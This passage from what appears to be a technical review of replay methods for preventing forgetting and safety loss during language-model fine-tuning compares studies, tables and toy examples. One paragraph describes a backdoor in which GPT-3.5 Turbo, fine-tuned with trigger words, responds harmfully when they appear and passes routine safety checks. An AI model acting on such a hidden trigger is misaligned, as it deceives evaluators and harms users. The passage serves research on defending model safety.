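With generated replay, all four models were safer than before fine-tuning. The rewritten refusals seem to explain most of the difference. For Llama 3, replaying the generated data without filtering or rewriting gave a rate of 5.91%, barely better than no replay. Leaving out the unsafe answers gave 4.99%, and rewriting them gave 0.58%. Ordinary self-generated replay copies a model's faults, here its occasional compliance with harmful requests. WildGuard both selected the answers to rewrite and scored the final results, which may favour the method slightly.

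Replaying BeaverTails examples made Llama 3 about five times as likely to respond harmfully as fine-tuning with no safety data. Fang and colleagues attribute this to poor or noisy examples, though they did not isolate the cause. Aegis worked slightly better than generated replay on Mistral but made OLMo 2 worse. A developer who replaces generated replay with a public dataset therefore needs to test the result on the particular model.

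OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developer published the original safety data. Replaying that data gave a harmful-response rate of 0.60%, compared with 0.50% for the generated examples. This shows that generated examples can match the originals, but the rate was only 0.95% with no replay, so fine-tuning had done little damage for either to prevent. The generated requests were closer to the originals than those in public datasets were, scoring 0.455 against an average of 0.293 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Fang and colleagues describe the difference as minimal, but 0.455 is still far from a close match.

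Replay changed accuracy on the new tasks by less than a percentage point in most cases. Mistral was an exception. Its accuracy on a pronoun test fell from 82.4% to 73.1%, though its results varied widely between runs. The main omission is a test of over-refusal, because a model that learned to refuse anything resembling the 38 topics would also have had a low harmful-response rate.

### Supervised replay or matching the original model

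Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured over-refusal and distinguished two ways of learning from the same replayed examples. Supervised replay uses the next-token loss on supplied answers. Output matching penalises the squared difference between the model's token scores and the original model's, much like the KL loss on replayed text.

Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned in sequence on completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. The replay buffer held 500 examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests worded to look harmful, with helpful answers. Replay therefore made up 9% of the training data at each stage. No other buffer size was tested, so the results do not show whether 100 examples would have been enough or whether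 2,000 would have caused more over-refusal.

The table gives results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The harmful-response rate comes from 240 harmful requests, and the over-refusal rates come from 500 difficult harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 250 easier ones in XSTest.

| Model and training | Harmful responses | Over-refusal, difficult prompts | Over-refusal, easier prompts |
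|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral, output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama, output matching | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
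| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

On Mistral, supervised replay lowered the harmful-response rate by 51.1 points relative to the original model and raised over-refusal on difficult prompts by 53.4 points. Output matching lowered the harmful-response rate by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1, so it did much less harm to ordinary use. With both methods, over-refusal rose by roughly one point for each point the harmful-response rate fell.

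Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and 100 are harmless but look dangerous. Compared with the original Mistral, supervised replay would prevent about five harmful responses and cause about 53 unnecessary refusals. A company whose customers rarely mention sensitive subjects might accept this, but a medical or legal service probably would not.

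On Llama, output matching was the better choice. The original model already refused most harmful requests, and supervised replay lowered its harmful-response rate by only 4.6 points while raising over-refusal on the easier prompts from 4.8% to 24.9%. Output matching prevented the increase in harmful responses without this rise in over-refusal. It also preserved an existing fault in Llama, which originally refused 72.4% of the difficult harmless prompts.

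The results for the two models show that output matching is suitable when the developer is happy with the original model's refusals, and supervised replay when the developer wants to change them. The contrast was the same on Gemma-2-9B-IT, tested in one task order. Supervised replay reduced harmful responses from the original 2.1% to 1.2% but raised over-refusal from 79.0% to 91.6%. Output matching kept harmful responses at 2.1% and raised over-refusal to 82.4%.

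Using both losses gave results between those of the separate methods on Mistral. On Llama, it kept harmful responses almost as low as supervised replay did and caused less than half as much over-refusal on easier prompts. Filling the buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, while still using both losses, reduced Mistral's over-refusal on difficult prompts by 11 to 15 points in two task orders but raised harmful responses by 1 to 6 points. Adding harmless examples that look dangerous seems the most direct way to limit over-refusal, but even the balanced buffer left it at about 50%.

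Reusing a small buffer may contribute to the problem. The model made three passes over each task's data, with the whole buffer included in every pass, so by the end it had trained on the same 350 refusals nine times. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test a buffer with fresh examples at each stage.

Without replay, task order made a large difference. Across all six orders, the final harmful-response rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama. Science questions did the most damage when they came last. On Llama, they raised the rate to only 10.4% as the first task, but the final rate averaged 47.7% in the orders that ended with them. Testing a fine-tuning task in isolation can therefore badly underestimate the damage it does to a model already fine-tuned on others. Using both replay losses kept the rate between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral and between 0.8% and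 2.1% on Llama in every order.

Scores on the three new tasks were similar with and without replay, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the over-refusal. Preserving a model's internal representation of refusal did not reliably predict safe behaviour. Automatic classifiers made all the judgements, and none of the tests used attacks that adapt to the model.

### When the new data contains harmful examples

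Companies that let customers upload their own training data face a harder problem, because the new data may teach the model to comply with harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled them, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film-review classification or code. The replay buffer held safety examples equal to 5% of the new data.

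Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems raised the harmful-response rate to 66.0%. Replaying safety examples with output matching kept the rate at 0.5%, but mathematics accuracy was 22.0% instead of 24.8%. Elastic weight consolidation, which uses no replayed examples, left the harmful-response rate at 44.8%. Replay had a smaller advantage on film reviews, where the harmful-response rate reached only 6.2% with ordinary fine-tuning.

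Another method used the stored examples without training on them directly. It compares the gradient of the new data, $g_{\mathrm{new}}$, with the gradient of the safety data, $g_{\mathrm{safe}}$. If their dot product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of $g_{\mathrm{new}}$:

$$g=g_{\mathrm{new}}-\frac{g_{\mathrm{new}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\mathrm{safe}}$$

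For example, if $g_{\mathrm{new}}=(3,-1)$ and $g_{\mathrm{safe}}=(0,1)$, the update uses $(3,0)$. This prevents a first-order increase in the safety loss but does not reduce a loss that has already risen. This method kept the harmful-response rate below 2% when the fine-tuning data was harmless. When harmful requests with harmful answers made up 10% of the mathematics data, the rate was 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for output matching and 76.7% with no protection. Output matching held the rate to 4.8% even when 30% of the data was harmful.

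The number of safety examples mattered little. With 10% harmful data, cutting the buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised the harmful-response rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. This agrees with the early findings on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where most of the benefit came from the first few hundred examples. However, a buffer this small might not cover a sudden change in the kind of attack.

Over-refusal was between 8.9% and 16.1% after output matching, depending on the task, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the extra safety data, but ordinary fine-tuning is a misleading baseline because it removes mistaken refusals along with justified ones. A fair test also needs the rate before fine-tuning. In the later experiments on Mistral, over-refusal was 18.1% after output matching and 3.9% without replay, but the original model's rate was already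 13.0%. Some of the over-refusal on LLaMA2 may likewise have been there before fine-tuning.

Replay can also help to hide an attack. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, each with three nonsense words at the end of the request, and 100 ordinary refusals without those words. The model then responded harmfully to only 4.2% of normal harmful requests but to 63.3% of those containing the three words. The refusals had trained it to behave safely when the words were absent, so it would have passed a routine safety check.

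### Protecting safety over many domains

*SafeAnchor* combines replay with restrictions on the direction in which weights can move. Guo and colleagues adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law and code in turn, training LoRA adapters on 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score is the average of three percentages: refusals of harmful requests, truthful answers, and freedom from bias. After all three domains, the score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with no protection, to 64.8 when 10% of each training set was safety examples from BeaverTails, and to 85.2 with *SafeAnchor*.

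The method uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in weight space that most affect the model's responses to them. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect. During fine-tuning, it removes most of each gradient's component along those directions, so learning takes place mainly in the others. It also applies a KL loss on the safety examples.

After each domain, the method tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the result has dropped by more than 5% from the original, the method trains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current domain's data. This extra training was needed after only 3 of 15 domains in five repeated runs, and each time it recovered two to three points.

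Restricting the gradients raised the final score from 43.6 to 82.4. The KL loss then added 1.3 points, and triggered replay added another 1.5. Because Guo and colleagues added the components in that order, replay had little left to repair, and its 1.5 points don't measure what it could achieve alone. The BeaverTails mix gives a rough idea of that, since it recovered 21 points without any restriction on the gradients.

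BeaverTails helped in Guo and colleagues' experiments but did harm in the *GR-SAP* experiments, perhaps because the models had lost different amounts of safety. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher, and unprotected fine-tuning removed about half of the safety score, so even mediocre safety data could restore some of it. The *GR-SAP* models had lost much less, so poor examples could easily make them worse.

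In an extension to five domains, the score fell to 24.9 with no protection, 50.9 with the BeaverTails mix and 81.6 with *SafeAnchor*. *SafeAnchor* lost about two points per domain, with no sign of levelling off. This may be partly because the KL loss compares the model with its version from just before the current domain, so small declines become part of the next reference. Comparing it with the original model would avoid this.

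*SafeAnchor* lengthened training by about 30% and lowered scores on the new domains' tests by 1.3 points. Its safety score does not measure over-refusal, and general conversation scores, which hardly changed, would not reveal it. Over-refusal is worth checking because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that it rose with Safe LoRA, an older method that restricts weight changes without replay. On Llama, Safe LoRA reduced harmful responses from 38.3% to 20.3% after three tasks but raised over-refusal on difficult prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%.

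## When does replay fail to prevent forgetting?

Replay reduced forgetting in most of the experiments described so far but seldom eliminated it. Nemotron 12B still lost 3.6 points of accuracy while learning legal text, even though replayed text made up half of its training mixture. More replay would prevent some of these losses. Others come from the size of the model, the learning rate or the choice of examples, and in those cases extra replay can waste computing time or even increase forgetting.

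### Too little spare capacity

Replay cannot prevent forgetting once pretraining has filled a language model's storage capacity, because the model then has to overwrite something old to store something new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of this capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would give a model with 6 million parameters at most 3 megabytes.

To test this, they pretrained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, and another model on only 20 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, using a KL loss on self-generated text as replay, and repeated the fine-tuning with different values of $\lambda$, the weight of the replay loss, to see which combinations of English and Spanish loss each model could reach. The lightly pretrained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. With the heavily pretrained model,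 raising $\lambda$ preserved more of its English but made it worse at Spanish.

A model with one or two weights behaves the same way. Suppose the old text needs a weight $w$ to be 0 and the new text needs it to be 1, with losses $w^2$ and $(1-w)^2$. Training then converges to $w=1/(1+\lambda)$. Now add a second weight $u$ that affects only the new text, so its loss becomes $(1-w-u)^2$. Both weights start at 0.

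| $\lambda$ | One weight: old loss | One weight: new loss | Two weights: old loss | Two weights: new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No value of $\lambda$ makes both losses small when the model has one weight, but any positive value does when it has two, given enough training, because the replay loss pushes the change into the spare weight.

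Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on Spanish until it reached a fixed loss or had made 100 passes over the data. With weak replay, every model reached the target loss but forgot a great deal. The small and heavily pretrained models never reached it with strong replay. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but size mattered less than replay. When models of many sizes learned mathematics, a strong KL loss removed most of the forgetting in all of them.

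Heavy pretraining is common. Training uses compute most efficiently at about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but developers who want small models that are cheap to run may use up to 60,000. However, most of these experiments used models of 46 million parameters or fewer. In Marek and colleagues' one billion-parameter test, Llama-3.2-1B learned Verilog with almost no forgetting, so it evidently had room for the task. In the German runs, Qwen3.5 4B lost 6.7 points even with 65% replay, and the 9B model lost 2.9. Those losses are consistent with a capacity limit, but gaps in the replayed text could also explain them.

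If limited capacity is the problem, the developer can start from a larger model or one with less pretraining, or decide which old skills to give up. A developer who controls pretraining can also include the new material from the start, which worked better than replay on most subjects.

### A learning rate that is too high

Marek and colleagues also pretrained small models at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned each at several rates until it reached that loss on Spanish. With or without replay, the models that forgot least were pretrained at a high rate and fine-tuned at a low one. A high pretraining rate tends to leave the weights in a flatter region of the loss surface, where moving them a given distance raises the loss less.

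Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduces forgetting only up to a point. Below that, the model follows almost the same path in smaller steps, so a tenth of the rate takes ten times as many steps and hardly reduces forgetting further. With replayed text in every batch, models could learn Spanish at a high rate, and so in much less time, without the forgetting that high rates otherwise cause.

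Replay is the wrong remedy when the learning rate is too high. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B without replay on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, a Chinese test of whether a comment supports or opposes something. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, accuracy on the new task rose by 12.0 points, and the model kept 97.0% of the answers it had previously got right on four other tests. At $10^{-5}$, it kept 32.9% of them, and its accuracy on the new task fell by 2.1 points. Adding replay to the second run would address the forgetting but not the learning rate that caused it. The safe rate depends on the model, since Qwen3-4B learned the same task well at $10^{-5}$ in another experiment in the paper.

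Long runs need similar care, as the smallest InstructGPT model showed when it slipped below GPT-3 towards the end of a double-length run.

### Skills missing from the replayed data

A replay loss acts directly only on the replayed text and protects other behavior indirectly, through shared weights. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of replayed texts, instruction-following scores fell by 43 points when the KL loss used the new task's answers, by 14 when it used samples from a bare start token, and by about 3 when it used the model's own answers to general instructions. The start-token samples also protected skills unevenly, with scores falling by 6 points in mathematics and 16 in coding.

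Cho and colleagues tested how far replaying some tasks protects performance on others. They trained Qwen3-4B on the C-STANCE task and measured its accuracy on four tests that were not part of the replay, covering school science, pronouns, physical common sense and arithmetic word problems. Average accuracy on these tests fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 with one earlier task replayed. With four tasks replayed, it rose by 0.9 points using real examples and by 1.1 using examples the model had written. The gain on C-STANCE was about 28 points in all four cases.

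Replaying a wider range of data also helped when the new task was medical questions. Replaying academic knowledge, school mathematics, common-sense questions and yes/no questions together preserved more correct answers on the four separate tests than replaying only the first two or only the last two. Replaying all four beat the better pair by 4.4 points in a 600-million-parameter model and by 3.0 points in a 4-billion-parameter model.

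When there was room to replay only two of the four tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model given information about the new task chose two that preserved 95.7% of previously correct answers. A random choice preserved 92.9%, and replaying all four preserved about 96%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model chose no better than random, and a 600-million-parameter model did slightly worse than random.

However, the four separate tests resembled the replayed tasks. A model that practises school mathematics will probably keep its skill at arithmetic word problems. The results are weaker evidence about abilities less similar to the replayed tasks, such as refusing harmful requests or writing in a rarely used language, and a developer who cares about those should include them in the replay data.

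### Words the new data never uses

Gaps also occur at the level of single tokens. In a language model's last layer, every token $t$ has its own row of weights $w_t$, called its output embedding. The network turns the preceding text into a vector $h$, and the dot product of $h$ and $w_t$ gives the token's score. If $p_t$ is the token's probability and $y$ is the token that really came next, the gradient of the next-token loss is

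$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=\big(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\big)\,h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 if $t$ is the right token and 0 otherwise. When a model trains on Korean, an English word such as "harbour" is almost never the right token. Its bracket is therefore always positive, and every step pushes its score down.

These pushes are tiny, because the model already gives the word a very low probability in Korean text. But Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's step:

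$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. If a gradient always has the same sign, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are about the same size, so the step is close to $\eta$ even when the gradient is small. A weight with a constant gradient of $10^{-3}$ moves by $\eta$ at each step, and one with a gradient of $10^{-7}$ still moves by $0.91\eta$. The output embedding of "harbour" therefore drifts almost as fast as it would if the data contained useful information about the word.

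In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), Han, Song and Park found that much forgetting comes from this drift. They trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean and froze one group of weights at a time. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, without making them worse at Korean. Freezing the matching input embeddings made almost no difference, since an input embedding changes only when its token appears.

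Their remedy is to raise $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ only for the output embeddings. In the example above, the weight with the larger gradient still moves by $0.91\eta$, while the other now moves by only $0.001\eta$. The higher $\epsilon$ removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, without making them worse at learning Korean. The change takes one line of code and needs no earlier data. Results vary between runs. Three runs of the 410-million-parameter model reduced forgetting by 43.8%, but six reduced it by 32.7%, below the published range, because two of the six benefited little.

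Han and colleagues also combined the change with a small amount of replay. The table gives the share of forgetting that each remedy removed.

| Model learning Korean | 1% replay | Higher $\epsilon$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.7% | 69.5% | 79.8% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 38.4% | 42.9% | 74.4% |

If the two remedies worked independently, the combined figures would be 78.0% and 64.8%, so neither makes the other redundant. A small replay sample probably misses many rare tokens. In a run of 40 million tokens, 1% replay is about 400,000 tokens, and a token that occurs once per million has a 67% chance of never appearing in the sample. A KL loss on the replayed text should leave a smaller gap than the next-token loss, because it penalizes changes in every token's probability at each position.

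Raising $\epsilon$ helped test scores as well as the loss. Pythia-6.9B lost 3.21 points on five capability tests after learning mathematics with 1% replay, but only 0.52 when the developers also raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$.

Developers can estimate the risk of forgetting before training by measuring the share of positions in a sample of old text where the next token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the 410-million-parameter model, this share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean, and loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66, respectively. Within each model, the share correctly ranked the new subjects by how much forgetting they caused, but it did not reliably predict how much different models would forget.

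When the new data uses familiar words, most of the forgetting happens outside the output embeddings. When the models learned English instructions from Alpaca, raising Adam's $\epsilon$ on the output embeddings removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Raising $\epsilon$ in the rest of the network removed more but reduced new learning in one of two tests, since the same weights hold old and new skills. The method also depends on Adam's rescaling, so it may not apply to optimisers such as Muon. It has to be used during training, because undoing the drift afterwards reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

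### When replay makes forgetting worse

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that replaying a few old examples can cause more forgetting than replaying none. The proof is for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, and the effect can appear in a case with only three inputs.

Suppose a model has learned two old examples, A with inputs (1, 0, 0) and B with inputs (0.4, 0.9, 0.2). The right answer to both is 0, and the model predicts both exactly because its three weights are all 0. The new example has inputs (0, 1, 0) and the answer 2. Gradient descent finds the weights that fit every example in the training mix and are closest to its starting point.

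| Replayed | Final weights | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 3.24 |
| A | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 3.24 |
| B | (−3.6, 2, −1.8) | 12.96 | 0 |
| A and B | (0, 2, −9) | 0 | 0 |

The new example fixes the second weight at 2, which makes the prediction for B wrong. Replaying B corrects this by changing the other two weights, and most of that change falls on the first weight, which A depends on. The total error on old examples is then four times the error without replay. Replaying A or B at random gives an expected error of 8.1, compared with 3.24 without replay. Replaying both eliminates the error, so the model can fit all three examples.

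Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found that in a long sequence of tasks, replaying one badly chosen example can make forgetting persist when it would otherwise fade as tasks accumulate. They also found that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. In the setting they studied, replay cannot hurt if there was no forgetting to begin with, and on average it does not hurt if the two tasks constrain the weights in sufficiently different ways.

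The same pattern appeared in small neural networks. One network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 6s, then 1s from 7s. Replaying one or two old images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. When the tasks were instead 0s versus 1s, then 6s versus 7s, replaying even one image reduced forgetting. The researchers suspect this is because 0s and 6s look alike, so the boundary between them depends heavily on which images the network sees again.

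The proof shows that replay can cause harm, but not that it commonly does so in language models. It assumes a linear model that exactly fits very few replayed examples. Developers of language models usually replay hundreds or thousands of varied examples, and in Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' experiments the harm disappeared as the number of replayed examples grew. Even so, using replay to protect one behaviour in a language model can probably shift the change onto a related behaviour that wasn't replayed.

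Two language-model results look similar but may have other causes. Replaying problems from the previous difficulty level increased forgetting in seven of nine mathematics experiments by Yang and colleagues, though memorisation could explain that. Shi and colleagues replayed a public dataset's answers to general instructions, which reduced forgetting on average but lowered SmolLM3-3B's academic knowledge scores by 18.2 points in one subject and 12.3 in the other. No other method they tried lowered either score by more than 4.6 points. The answers' unfamiliar style is a more likely cause than geometry. Next-token replay of another developer's text similarly backfired with Verilog. In either case, a developer can detect the harm only by running the same fine-tuning without replay and comparing the results skill by skill.

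### Buffers the model memorises

Researchers worried early on that a model would simply memorise a small replay buffer. *Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) describes later work on image classifiers, which found that networks do memorise the replayed images perfectly, but replay still helps with images they haven't seen.

Training a language model repeatedly on the same replay buffer can worsen its predictions by making continuations missing from the buffer less probable. Suppose two words are equally likely to follow a phrase, but the buffer contains only one of them. Each pass makes that word more probable and the other less probable. If the missing word's probability falls from 50% to 1%, its loss rises from 0.7 to 4.6 nats.

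Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, studied small models that make repeated passes over one body of text, which they call replay although the text is not from an earlier stage. In models with an added memory table for two- and three-token sequences, training and validation loss fell together during the first pass, but a large gap opened abruptly when the second began. Rare sequences caused most of the gap, and increasing the text from 6 million to 994 million tokens shrank it by more than a factor of ten. An ordinary transformer showed only a very small gap even after 20 passes. Small replay buffers are therefore a greater concern for models with such memory tables.

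In the *In-Cell Learning* experiment, an ordinary model memorised a fixed buffer over 24 epochs and did far worse on held-out text. But memorisation and forgetting don't always go together. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Olmo3-7B models memorised the worked solutions they trained on almost perfectly after 16 passes, whether there were 200 solutions or 3,200. These models were overfitting by the standard measures, but they forgot less than models trained on more solutions with fewer repeats.

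Damage from repeating the same text may appear only after later training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 579 solutions about eight times each and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out mathematics problems. After one pass of ordinary instruction tuning, the first solved 86.0% and the second 94.8%. A third copy revisited the same 579 problems but saw a different correct solution each time, and it kept its score, so the harm came from repeating the same text rather than from having few problems. After a harsher later stage, five updates of reasoning training recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

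Sheikh repeated the new training data rather than a replay buffer, so the result applies to buffers only by analogy. Still, it suggests that keeping the old prompts and having the model write new answers to them would be an easy precaution.

Enlarging the buffer is less reliable. *CL$^2$GEC* (2025) is a benchmark in which models learn to correct Chinese grammar in one academic discipline after another. Qwen2.5's score peaked at 31.13 with a 5% buffer and fell to 29.92 with 10%, while LLaMA3 did best with 2%.

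### Losses that averages hide

Replay can also appear to succeed when it hasn't, because average accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers become wrong. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions without replay and compared its answers on four other tests before and after. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right.

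Retention is the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after training. If a model scored 80% on a test before training and 3.56% of all its answers then went from right to wrong, retention would be $1-3.56/80$, or 95.6%. Even with replay from four tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model retained 96.0% of its correct answers after training on 1,024 medical questions, and the 600-million-parameter model retained 88.7%.

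A model can lose a correct answer without losing the underlying skill, as with the checkpoints in *Agentic-OPD*. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models answered up to 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end of training, and that many answers flipped back and forth between checkpoints. Correcting for guesses, as Harmon and colleagues do, removes some of this noise. Repeating the training with different random seeds should also help, because an answer the model loses in every run is more likely to reflect real forgetting.

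Averages across subjects can mislead in the same way. Harmon and colleagues found that after instruction tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 forgot 3.9% of common-sense questions but 23.4% of general knowledge questions.

A test's format can also hide losses. Shi and colleagues would have missed most of the damage from fine-tuning if they had used only their academic knowledge test, which requires no written answer. On one group of reasoning tasks, the share of responses from which the scoring program could extract no answer rose from 6% to 45%. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose responses had shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.84 on three of the tests). Response length is therefore a good warning sign, and developers can measure it on ordinary user prompts without an answer key.

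### Telling the causes apart

The table lists a typical symptom of each cause and a test that would help to confirm it.

| Cause | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Old scores recover only as new ones fall, whatever the replay weight | Train to convergence at several replay weights, then repeat with a larger model |
| Learning rate too high | The model forgets heavily and learns the new task badly | Cut the rate tenfold and allow ten times as many steps |
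| Missing skills | Replayed skills hold steady while others decline | Score the model on tasks that played no part in the replay |
| Unused words | Loss on old text rises most at tokens that are scarce in the new data | Count those tokens before training, then raise $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings in a short run |
| Interference | A skill declines further with replay than without it | Run the same fine-tuning without replay and with a broader buffer |
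| Memorised buffer | Loss falls on the replayed examples but rises on unseen text from the same source | Hold back some of the old data for testing, then replace the buffer with fresh examples |
| Losses hidden by averages | Overall accuracy is stable but many individual answers change, or responses get shorter | Count lost and gained answers separately over several training runs, and include tests with written answers |
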